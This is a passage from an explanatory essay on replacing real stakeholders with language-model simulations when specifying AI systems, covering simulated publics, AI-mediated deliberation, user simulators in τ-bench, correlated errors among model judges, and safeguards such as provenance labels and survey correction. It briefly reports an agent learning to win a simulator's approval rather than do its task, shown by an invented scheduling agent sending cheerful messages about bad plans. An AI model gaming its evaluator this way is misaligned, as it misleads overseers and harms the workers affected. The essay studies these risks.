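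When 982 people ranked new answers, both versions matched the crowd's overall order in about three quarters of the comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that the core version therefore preserves most of the useful information. But an average ranking can easily miss the loss of a criterion that only a minority cares about, and they acknowledge that the core version often reflects dominant views.

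### Letting a model mediate

Another approach is to have a model help real people agree. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group could use the same procedure to discuss a rule for a chatbot.

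About five people each write a short opinion in private. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. Software runs an election with these predicted rankings to choose which drafts the participants see. The participants then rank those drafts themselves, and their real votes decide the winner. They write criticisms of it, the system produces revised drafts, and they vote again.

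Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, but the mediators were ordinary participants with some training, not professionals. People also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two thirds of the time. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the first versions represented minority views roughly in proportion to the minority's size, and the revisions gave those views extra weight. So a minority seems to benefit a good deal from the chance to criticise a draft.

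The predictions could still put some people at a disadvantage. If the model is less accurate about people who write non-standard English, it may discard drafts they would have liked before they see them. The essay suggests letting participants inspect and correct the predictions. It also proposes including 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 tables of ten and merging the tables' statements in stages. Participants could check each stage, whereas hardly anyone could tell whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions was accurate. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. The Habermas Machine does little for those relationships, because participants never talk to each other.

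A single statement can also hide a lasting disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposed combining the mathematics of voting with language models to answer open-ended questions. One aim of this work is to represent a population proportionally with several statements. With five statements for a hundred people, for example, any twenty who share a view should get a statement that suits them. In the sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) built a system of this kind called PROSE.

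In this approach, a model writes statements for groups of people and estimates how much each person would like them. The model starts from what people have written, but its estimates then replace their votes, so any guarantee of fair representation depends on how accurate those estimates are. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) goes further and treats the choice of almost every word as a collective decision, which would be impractical for real people to vote on.

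*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) involves real people even less. The researchers fine-tuned language models to take the places of particular individuals in a search for consensus, so each person's only input is the examples used in training. They define success as reaching an outcome equivalent to the one the real person's participation would have produced. That test is demanding when a representative's vote decides the matter, but weak when the person represented is in the minority. If three people out of ten object to a rule and the group adopts it anyway, three representatives who never object will produce the same outcome.

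### An objection that few people have written down

Suppose a company proposes that its model should never give medical advice and should tell people to see a doctor, and three in ten users object. Some live two days from the nearest clinic. Others live in a village where the clinic's receptionist is a cousin who would tell others about their visit. These users rarely write about such problems online, and hardly ever in English.

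If the company relies on AI feedback alone, nobody raises the objection and the model applies the rule. A simulated public would probably mention the distance, because plenty of people have written about remote clinics, but it might never mention the cousin. It could also badly underestimate the number of objectors, as happened when Wang and Siu simulated office workers' views of an audio tool. The company might then conclude that the rule had wide support and needed only a small clarification.

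On Polis, the objectors wouldn't have to explain themselves. Their votes would keep the rule's score below 0.723, no matter how the objectors were divided between the two opinion groups. Something similar may have happened to one of the 21 opening statements, which said the AI shouldn't act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical or legal advice. Anthropic's constitution had similar principles, but the public's had none, presumably because the statement scored too low. The votes don't show why people didn't support it, so a developer who wanted to write a better rule would have to go back and ask them.

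Voting also helps only the people who take part. Huang and colleagues left out everyone outside the United States and anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. OpenAI reached more countries, but villagers who didn't read English couldn't join. OpenAI also focused on widely shared preferences, so an objection from 30% of participants might not have led to a proposal, even if some of them had explained it well.

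The Habermas Machine would probably handle the cousin's case best. An objector could describe the problem in their opening paragraph, so the model wouldn't need to have encountered it in training. If the draft left the problem out, the objector could complain. With generative social choice, three in ten people should be enough to get at least one of the five statements, provided the model identifies their shared view. A digital representative would probably mention the cousin only if the person it represents had mentioned her in the training examples.

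Simulated publics could still save a company a lot of work before a vote. In Huang and colleagues' pilot runs, participants who saw no example statements were often confused, and a model could draft a wide range of examples. It could also cut hundreds of possible rules down to a number people have time to read. But the company would need the villagers' own votes to find out whether the rule about doctors is acceptable, and it would have to talk to some of them to learn about the receptionist.

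## How does a faulty stakeholder simulation become a misaligned system?

A wrong answer from a simulated stakeholder does harm only when a team copies it into the specification and trains or prompts a system to follow it. If the tests come from the same source, they contain the same mistake, and the system passes. The first people who can notice the fault are then those who use the system or live with its decisions.

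The following case is invented. A company employs 300 home-care workers, who visit elderly people to help them wash, eat and take their medicine. It is building an AI agent that plans the workers' rounds and texts them to arrange changes. The developers have no time for interviews, so they prompt a language model to answer as twenty care workers. In the model's answers, the workers want less driving, a fair share of free weekends and early notice of changes.

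The developers put these wishes into the system prompt and reward the agent in training for plans that satisfy them. A model writes the acceptance tests from the same list. In the test conversations, a language model called a user simulator plays a worker texting with the agent. The agent passes every test, and the company starts using it.

### A need that is not on the list

One client has dementia and opens her door only to two familiar workers. Everyone who does her round knows this, but nobody has written it down. The agent sends whichever worker is nearest, to reduce driving. The client doesn't open the door and misses her medicine, even though the agent followed its specification.

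A simulated worker might have mentioned that people with dementia like familiar faces, which is widely written about, but it could not have mentioned this client's door. The requirements that models produced overlapped little with those of the European health-data project, which suggests that such omissions may be common.

Capable models often fail to fill gaps in a specification by themselves. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tested this in *DevIntent* with 49 short programming problems. They removed details from each description and turned every removed detail into a hidden test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 saw only the shortened description and one visible test, and both passed the visible tests more than 92% of the time. Averaged across problems, 54.5% of Sonnet's solutions that passed the visible test and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test.

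In one problem, the models had to return the unique elements of a list. The developer also wanted them in ascending order but didn't say so, and none of the passing solutions returned them that way. When the task was to find the prime factors of a number, the solutions always met the same unstated requirement, because the usual method produces the factors in ascending order. For more than nine problems in ten, either all of a model's passing solutions broke a hidden constraint or none did, so asking the model again would rarely have revealed the omission.

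The percentages are probably too pessimistic for everyday work. Some hidden details were arbitrary, such as reversing any text that contains no letters, and a human programmer wouldn't have guessed them either. But the visible tests gave no sign that anything was missing, and the home-care company has no such sign either.

### A plan that suits the typical worker

About 260 of the company's workers drive and 40 take the bus. Simulated members of a group tend to be more alike than real ones, and all twenty simulated workers drive. The agent therefore leaves ten minutes between visits. In the first month, drivers arrive two minutes late on average and bus users 25 minutes late. The average for all 300 is about five minutes, well within the company's target of ten, so the monthly report doesn't reveal the bus users' delays.

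The text messages could cause a similar problem, because an agent may understand some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked for this problem in τ-bench, a popular test in which an AI agent serves the customers of a made-up shop or airline. Normally a language model plays a customer with instructions, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. Software then checks whether the agent updated the records correctly and gave the customer the right information.

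First the researchers changed only the simulated customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, but it succeeded in 67.0% of the 115 shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that updated its simulator could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in its agent. The researchers can't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training.

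Next, people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the agent's success rate in five runs with a simulated customer: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If simulated customers are good stand-ins, the agent should succeed about as often with people at each level. The calibration error measures how far it departs from this:

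calibration error = sum over all levels of (share of human conversations at that level × gap between the two success rates)

The gap is the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. For the American participants, two of the six levels stood out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21.0 points. The mean of these two gaps is 25.9 points. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1.

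Ignoring the direction of the gaps matters here because they have opposite signs and would otherwise partly cancel. If the 21.0 counted as negative, the two would average only 4.9 points. The gaps also partly cancel in the agent's overall success rate, which was 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with the Americans. A team that compared only those two figures would think its simulator was fairly accurate.

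The way the researchers chose the hardest tasks probably explains part of the gap on them. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in ten will still fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so its true success rate on some of the "0%" tasks may have been above zero. Task selection is a weaker explanation for the gap at the 60% level, where the simulation was too optimistic.

The calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6%). This difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was larger (33.4% compared with 52.1%), though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. All the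 Standard American English speakers were White and all the others were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from everything else that differs between the groups.

The standard simulation did not show this disparity because it produced a single success rate for everyone. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for Standard English speakers, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The home-care company could likewise make its simulation less accurate for other staff if it adjusted the simulated workers until their messages resembled those of one group.

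### Simulated workers who say yes

On a Friday, the agent texts a worker to ask whether she can take an extra visit on Sunday. The simulated workers always answered politely and usually agreed, so the developers never decided what the agent should do if a worker didn't reply. The real worker is driving when the message arrives. She sees it that evening and is too annoyed to answer, and the agent schedules her for Sunday.

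Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how agreeable simulated users are. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench shopping and air travel tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

The researchers scored each model's likeness to real users from 0 to 100, averaging six parts: how the simulated customer phrases things, how much information she gives at a time, how she handles uncertainty and questions, how she reacts when something goes wrong, how closely the agent's success with her matches its success with people, and how she rates the conversation. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7, which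 is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

GPT-4o's manners were typical of the simulated customers. It used words like "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages were three words or shorter, while 29.0% of people's were. In a task about returning an air purifier, a person typed only a name and a postcode, got an error, tried again and needed eight turns, whereas GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, a person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to the booking.

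Simulated customers like these make an agent look better than it is. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. A company that relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in a hundred conversations with real customers and get about 36.

More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, slightly less than the older and much smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. The GPT models were the exception and tended to become more lifelike as their general ability rose. Instructions didn't solve the problem either in a small trial on 50 tasks, where the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but it also expressed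 more uncertainty than people do, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The automatic check was another source of false confidence. People felt that a third of the conversations it passed had failed or only partly succeeded. They also rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the check had failed. Customers can't see the shop's records, so they may have missed some real errors, and τ-bench has known mistakes in its tasks and scoring. Even so, a team that relied only on the check would have a poor idea of how its customers feel.

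Simulated users can also mislead a team about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In 62.2% of the human failures, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer, who had misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A product team should probably treat many of these as design problems, since real customers will keep misunderstanding things.

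Both studies tested agents, not requirements, so they show how a simulated user behaves in a conversation but not whether it would have asked for the right product. Their participants were also playing a role. Someone pretending to return an air purifier has less reason to get angry than someone who paid for one, so real customers might be even less cooperative. Each study used one agent for its human conversations. Models released since then could well score higher, but the results for Claude and Gemini are a reason to check.

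Published measures of simulator quality may not catch an overly agreeable simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three sets of these measures by planting ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. Each set detected only five or six of the ten. When the planted fault was an instruction to approve broken work, the combined scores favoured the faulty simulators over the normal ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had chosen those faults themselves.

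An agent trained with such a simulator can also learn to win the simulator's approval instead of doing its task, according to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026). The home-care agent, for example, might learn to write cheerful messages about bad plans, because simulated workers accept bad plans as readily as good ones.

### Preferences that stop at the training date

When the model's training data ended, the company didn't pay its workers for driving between visits, and the workers hated long drives. The company has since begun to pay for travel time. Some workers would now happily drive further for more paid hours, but the simulated workers still ask for less driving. The agent therefore schedules visits close together, which cuts these workers' pay.

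This fault is inferred from how models learn, and no experiment in this section measured how often it happens. The developers could mention the new pay rule in the prompt, but the model would have to guess how the workers had reacted to it. Switching to a newer model would help only if somebody reran the simulation and rewrote the requirements.

Interviews go out of date too. If the company had interviewed twenty real workers before the change, its specification would contain the same mistake. But those workers would know the company had asked them about driving, and some might call to say their answer had changed.

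### Blind spots that the checks share

The company has three chances to notice that a need is missing. One model drafts the requirements, another plays the workers and a third writes the tests. Suppose that each misses a particular need with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second and third checks add nothing and the probability stays at 30%, about eleven times as high.

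Real models fall in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority view of a hundred people, and each model was wrong about 30% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rate would all be wrong on fewer than one.

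A formula from survey statistics converts such results into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people also share errors, but much less.

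A correlation of that size would remove much of the benefit of the home-care company's three checks. In a rough model where the checks behave like a single check 39% of the time and independently otherwise, the probability that all three miss the need is 0.39 × 30% + 0.61 × 2.7%, or about 13%. That is better than the 30% for one check, but nearly five times the 2.7% for three independent checks.

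Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different developers.

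The pattern has continued with newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Their errors coincided much less with those of small open models. Any one of the three strong models is still a better check than a weak model because it made few errors, but a second strong model is unlikely to catch the errors that remain.

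Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell which models fail together. They used a compression program to estimate how differently 38 models generate text. After a correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance would produce.

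Most of these experiments used questions with agreed answers, unlike the question of what a care worker needs. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) comes closer because the models acting as judges had to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows real users two versions of something and records which does better. Two judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real results. A panel of sixteen votes was worth about two independent votes. A product manager who saw sixteen simulated users prefer the same version would be tempted to skip the real test, although their agreement would be weak evidence.

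In every experiment, the models answered questions they were given, so none of these figures measures how often models overlook the same need. Models might share omissions more or less often than they share wrong answers.

Tests can also copy an error from the code they are supposed to check. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written, and had models write tests for them. Tests written before any code existed caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Telling the model to reason step by step made no difference.

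*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a faulty program that compared two pieces of text stored in different formats and always reported them as different, even if the words were identical. A model that saw this program treated the behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required it.

The 25% rate is low partly because the researchers had left out programs with obvious faults. It also shows that independent tests written from the description alone can catch departures from the description but not errors in it. If the home-care company has a separate team write tests from its list of requirements, those tests will check that the driving times are short but miss the problem of the client with dementia behind a locked door.

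### From training to real users

A fault that every test misses may still make little difference in practice. Most studies of simulated users don't give the trained system to real people, but Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

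Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

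The twenty-point gain in simulation therefore brought no benefit to the people in the study. In an automatic evaluation based on real users' requests, the role-play method did produce a small improvement, but using a larger model to play the user brought no significant further gain. The assistant didn't get worse, so the experiment shows wasted effort and a misleading score, but not harm. It used a small assistant and writing tasks, in which a poor reply does the user little harm.

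The fine-tuned simulator's success is surprising because Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the four specialised simulators they tested, including one that other researchers had fine-tuned on real users' messages, were among the less lifelike. The tasks may explain the difference. The τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, which small specialised models do badly, while a person who wants help with a blog post can say almost anything. A simulator that works for one product may therefore be unsuitable for another.

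Purpose-built simulators also did well in *MIMESIS* (2026), where agents trained with a simulator built to copy realistic habits outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 on nine simulated users that were new to them. All nine were language models, so the result does not show whether people would notice an improvement.

Suh and colleagues' experiment is slightly reassuring about frozen preferences. They built another simulator from people's later conversations with other assistants. The assistant trained on the older conversations still did better with this simulator than the role-play assistants did, so the way people type to a chatbot may change slowly enough for older data to remain useful. We can't infer from this how quickly care workers change their minds when the company changes their pay.

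The experiments each tested one step of this sequence, mostly with programming, shopping or writing tasks. They showed that models follow a stated specification while breaking unstated requirements, that tests can inherit a program's errors, that simulated users make agents look more successful than they are, and that improvements seen in simulation can disappear with real people. None of them began with requirements from simulated stakeholders and followed the finished product to the people it affected, so the story of the home-care company is an inference from their combined results.

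The example also leaves out chances that a real company would have to break the sequence. A manager who used to be a care worker might read the requirements, or a trial on one round might expose the problem before all 300 workers have to use the agent. Some faults are easier to catch than others. The company would probably hear about the client with dementia on the first day, when a worker calls the office from outside her door. The bus users' lateness could go on for months, because it would show up in the company's figures only if somebody thought to separate bus users from drivers.

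## Which safeguards help, and how far?

The home-care company could have avoided some of its agent's faults by asking its workers a few questions, and others only by trying the agent on real rounds. Researchers and practitioners have proposed several safeguards for teams that simulate stakeholders. Most make the simulated answers more accurate or limit how a team uses them. Far fewer give the people being simulated some control, and there is hardly any evidence on how this works in practice.

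### Use the simulation only to rehearse

A simulated care worker can help an analyst notice that an interview question is vague or too technical. If the analyst then discards the simulated answers and interviews real care workers, the company still learns what those workers know, and they keep their voice and power. This is the safest use of simulation, though the evidence that it works comes from university courses.

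In Binkhonain and Alharbi's study of 69 students, the simulated stakeholder answered from a 700-word description of an app through which parents consult specialists about their children, and replied that it didn't know if a question went beyond the description. Fifty undergraduates interviewed either the simulated stakeholder or a member of staff with no technical background, and rated the staff as more realistic (4.45 out of 5, against 3.71). Later, 19 master's students interviewed both. Two instructors, who did not know which interviews were simulated, rated how often the students made mistakes such as asking vague questions, from 1 (rare) to 5 (frequent). The average was 2.5 with the simulated stakeholder and 3.6 with people.

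These scores describe the students' interviews with the model. The researchers didn't check whether practice on the model made anyone better at interviewing a person, and a model that answers from a tidy document may simply be easier to interview. Binkhonain and Alharbi mention an older simulator, VICO, whose users seemed to make fewer mistakes in a later live interview. But only 17 students took part in that test, and VICO limited them to ready-made questions.

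*Using Large Language Models to Develop Requirements Elicitation Skills* (Lojo, González and colleagues, 2025) compared interviewing a simulated client with a common classroom exercise, reading an interview transcript. After all 120 students had tried both, half interviewed GPT-4o in the role of a small-business owner and half read a transcript. Everyone then drew a diagram of what the planned software had to keep track of. Both groups took about 50 minutes and produced largely correct diagrams, but the students who interviewed GPT-4o recorded about half as many details (15 on average, compared with 28). The teachers' design had roughly 16 to 27, so recording more details was not necessarily better. Students found the interview more engaging and thought it helped them ask better questions, but the researchers did not test whether their questions improved.

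Rehearsing interviews with simulated users takes few resources, but it can teach bad habits. Simulated users tend to be polite and cooperative, so an analyst who has practised only on them may be unprepared for a care worker who answers in three words. *Teaching Agile Requirements Engineering* (Schön, Neumann and Silva da Silva, 2026) describes courses in which students interviewed simulated citizens and officials. After the teachers tuned their prompt for newer models, the personas became so efficient that students finished quickly. Several groups also saw no need to refine the requirements that a chatbot had written up from their interviews, because the text sounded plausible. In a company, answers from a rehearsal could likewise get into the specification because they sound plausible.

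### Tie every statement to a real person's words

An ordinary persona will answer almost any question. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a prototype that searches a store of real customer comments, such as social media posts, before each reply. Replies may contain only claims that those comments support, and must indicate when there is too little evidence. A summary afterwards links each claim to its sources. If a simulated patient objected to reminders that light up a shared phone, the hospital's developers could open the original complaint and check whether it was about a different kind of app, such as a dentist's.

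This should make the persona more accurate, and it preserves a little of people's voice because the team can read their own wording. But the evaluation was very limited. Fourteen experts in fields such as user research and product management tried the prototype and gave feedback in calls of up to an hour. They liked the source links but worried that the model might still stretch the evidence. Truss acknowledges that the study did not check whether the persona's answers were accurate. The study therefore suggests that professionals trust a persona more when it cites sources, but it does not show that the added trust is justified.

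A source link doesn't show how common an opinion is, or whether the person who wrote the comment would feel the same about a new product. The method also needs a large supply of comments, and people who post in public are an unusual group. Patients seldom discuss their depression on a hospital's social media page, and the care workers who know about the locked door have probably never posted about it. In such cases the persona's admission that it has no evidence is useful, because it shows the team what to ask. But Binkhonain and Alharbi's students found "I don't know" frustrating, and a team in a hurry may be tempted to turn this feature off.

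### Label simulated requirements as hypotheses

Readers of a finished requirements document usually can't tell whether a rule came from a real patient or a simulated one. A label would solve this. For its rule about diagnoses, the hospital might write: "Source: simulated patient, prompt 3. Status: unconfirmed. Check with ten patients, including some who share a phone." The label would stay until real patients had confirmed, changed or rejected the rule. This suits agile development, which, as Schön and colleagues explain, already treats requirements as hypotheses and refines them with feedback from users.

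Two proposals list other details to record. The checklist by Batzner and colleagues covers the task, the population, the source of the data, how realistic the set-up is and whothers could reproduce it. Truss proposes a "provenance card" for each persona, listing how many people and messages it draws on and which topics the data do not cover. The team should also record the model and its settings. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of setting up simulated survey samples and found that just a few choices could dramatically change how closely the samples matched human data.

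Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* why the status should remain "unconfirmed" even if the simulation seems convincing. They accept simulation for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiments to run with people, but not for confirming results unless researchers correct it with human data. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Each figure is the highest among several models. A model that came close to both would find an effect almost regardless of whether there was one. Similar caution is warranted when a simulated patient is enthusiastic about a feature.

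Confirmation can easily become a formality. If an analyst reads out a sensible rule and asks a patient whether she agrees, she will probably say yes and may never mention the reminders on her phone. It would be better to ask what worries her before showing her the simulated list. Done this way, labelling improves accuracy and gives real patients some say. It also creates work, and as the deadline approaches the team will be under pressure to mark everything as confirmed.

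### Let a model interview real people

A model can also ask the questions instead of answering them. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built two interviewing chatbots on GPT-4o, one with a three-sentence prompt and one with detailed guidelines. In 33 interviews, students played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort who wanted new software. The chatbot with the short prompt elicited 60.9% of the requirements fully and another 12.8% partly. The chatbot with guidelines made slightly fewer interviewing mistakes than the other, and both made about as many as trained student interviewers.

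The students had read a description of the business, and the researchers had taken the list of requirements from the same description. The test therefore shows that a chatbot can get people to pass on much of what they know, but not that it can help them discover what they need. There is little other evidence, and in early 2026 Jin and colleagues knew of only one closely related study of requirements interviews by language models.

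Korn and colleagues report several problems with using chatbots as interviewers. One chatbot invented a price for the project when the interviewee asked for an estimate, and one asked for an email address to arrange another meeting. It was unclear what the model's provider would do with the interview data. The chatbots could not see interviewees' faces or hear them hesitate. If people seemed short of time, the chatbots ended the interview quickly, sometimes without asking who else to consult.

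A model's ideas can also enter a specification through interviews with real people, where they are easier to miss. When one participant didn't know how customers would book and asked for help, the chatbot laid out a booking process. If she had accepted it, the specification would have attributed the model's idea to her. A team should therefore record who proposed each requirement, even in these interviews.

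Korn and colleagues expect the greatest benefit when there are many people to interview and human analysts follow up on the difficult points. The home-care company could interview all 300 of its workers this way. One of them might mention the client who opens her door only to familiar faces, and the 40 bus users would be hard to overlook. At half an hour each, the interviews would take 150 hours, which the company should pay for. They would bring out tacit knowledge that people can put into words when asked. They would also give workers a voice if somebody read the answers, but no power over the result.

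### Correct simulated answers with a human sample

Suppose the hospital wants to know how comfortable its patients would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, if the assistant reminded a relative about their appointments. It asks 100 patients, simulates the same 100, and also simulates 10,000 others. The simulated answers may be too favourable, but the 100 patients show by how much. A method called prediction-powered inference subtracts this error:

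corrected average = average simulated answer of the 10,000 − average error among the 100

Each error is a patient's simulated answer minus the real one. Suppose the 10,000 simulated answers average 3.9, while the 100 patients average 4.0 in the simulation and 3.4 in reality. The average error is 0.6, so the corrected average is 3.3. This is slightly below the real average of 3.4 because the simulated answers for these 100 patients were a little more favourable than those for patients in general.

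The same calculation can include a weight that controls how much the simulation counts:

corrected average = real average of the 100 − weight × (simulated average of the 100 − simulated average of the 10,000)

A weight of 1 gives 3.4 − (4.0 − 3.9), or 3.3 as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight depends on how well the simulated answers track the real ones. With that weight and an unlimited supply of simulated answers, n real people give as precise an average as a larger number would without the simulation:

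equivalent number of people = n / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. The simulation accounts for a share ρ² of the variation between people, so the survey has to estimate only the rest. At a correlation of 0.5, surveying 100 people gives the same precision as surveying 100/0.75, or about 133, without the simulation. At 0.9, the equivalent is 100/0.19, or about 526. A constant error doesn't lower the correlation, so a simulation that is always exactly one point too high can still be very useful, but even one with the right average adds nothing if its answers don't reflect differences between patients.

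Real results have been far below 526. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested in 19 studies correlated with their human counterparts at about 0.20, which would make 100 people worth 104. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, giving the models only facts such as age, education and income. On average, the best language models increased the equivalent number of people by 2.6% for health questions and 2.8% for opinions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased it by 12.2% and 7.5%.

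Language models may be more useful for a new product, when there are no earlier surveys to learn from. When Wei and Zhu had models predict how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. At that level, combining them with a survey of 100 people would make it about as precise as a survey of 124. Health was among the easier things to predict, however.

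*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) also proposes combining human answers with simulated ones, treating the human answers as the standard. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 real decisions.

The correction matters even when a model seems accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which 90% of a model's labels were correct, yet estimates based on them were badly biased. The estimates' 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time.

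The method also requires that the people asked and the people simulated represent the same population, and that the model has not learned from the answers it is predicting. Wei and Zhu point out that the correction doesn't repair a survey that some kinds of people refuse to answer. The correction can also be unstable for small groups, because an error estimated from, say, five bus users would be mostly noise. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that there is no universal threshold for how much human data is enough. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions before collecting any.

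The main cost is the human survey. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough real answers to measure the error would be just as happy with those answers alone. Most product teams probably would be happy with the real answers alone if adding simulated ones brought a gain of about 3%.

For requirements, a bigger limitation is that the formula uses only answers to a question somebody has already written. If the hospital asks how patients feel about sending reminders to relatives, a more precise estimate of their answers won't reveal that the reminders appear on a shared phone. When 100 people are "worth 526", still only 100 people can add a comment at the bottom of the form. The correction improves accuracy but can't make up for lost voice, tacit knowledge or power.

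### Give people consent, correction and a veto

A care worker can't object to a simulation of her that she doesn't know about. A right of consent would require the company to ask her before building one from her interviews or messages. A right of correction would let her read what the simulation said and change it. A veto would let her or her representatives stop the company from using the simulation or adopting a requirement based on it. If the finished agent gave her a round she couldn't complete, a right of appeal would let her take the matter to somebody with the authority to change the specification.

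Documented cases of people holding a veto over simulations of themselves in a requirements project are hard to find. The repair workers' union at Örebro halted a planning system, and German works councils can block some monitoring software, but these are powers over the system itself. They suggest that a veto is workable when an organisation backs it. Consultation adds no new obligation for a company where the law already requires it.

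*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people can correct a model's picture of them. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, then spent two hours judging a model's account of their values and its attempts to answer as them. They objected when the model gave too much weight to things they had mentioned in passing, missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes. However, they only judged the imitation and did not decide whether anyone could use it.

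Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the model systematically overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. People with a right to correct their portraits may therefore miss errors that make the portraits more persuasive. Yun and colleagues warn that AI systems could mislead people by appearing to understand them.

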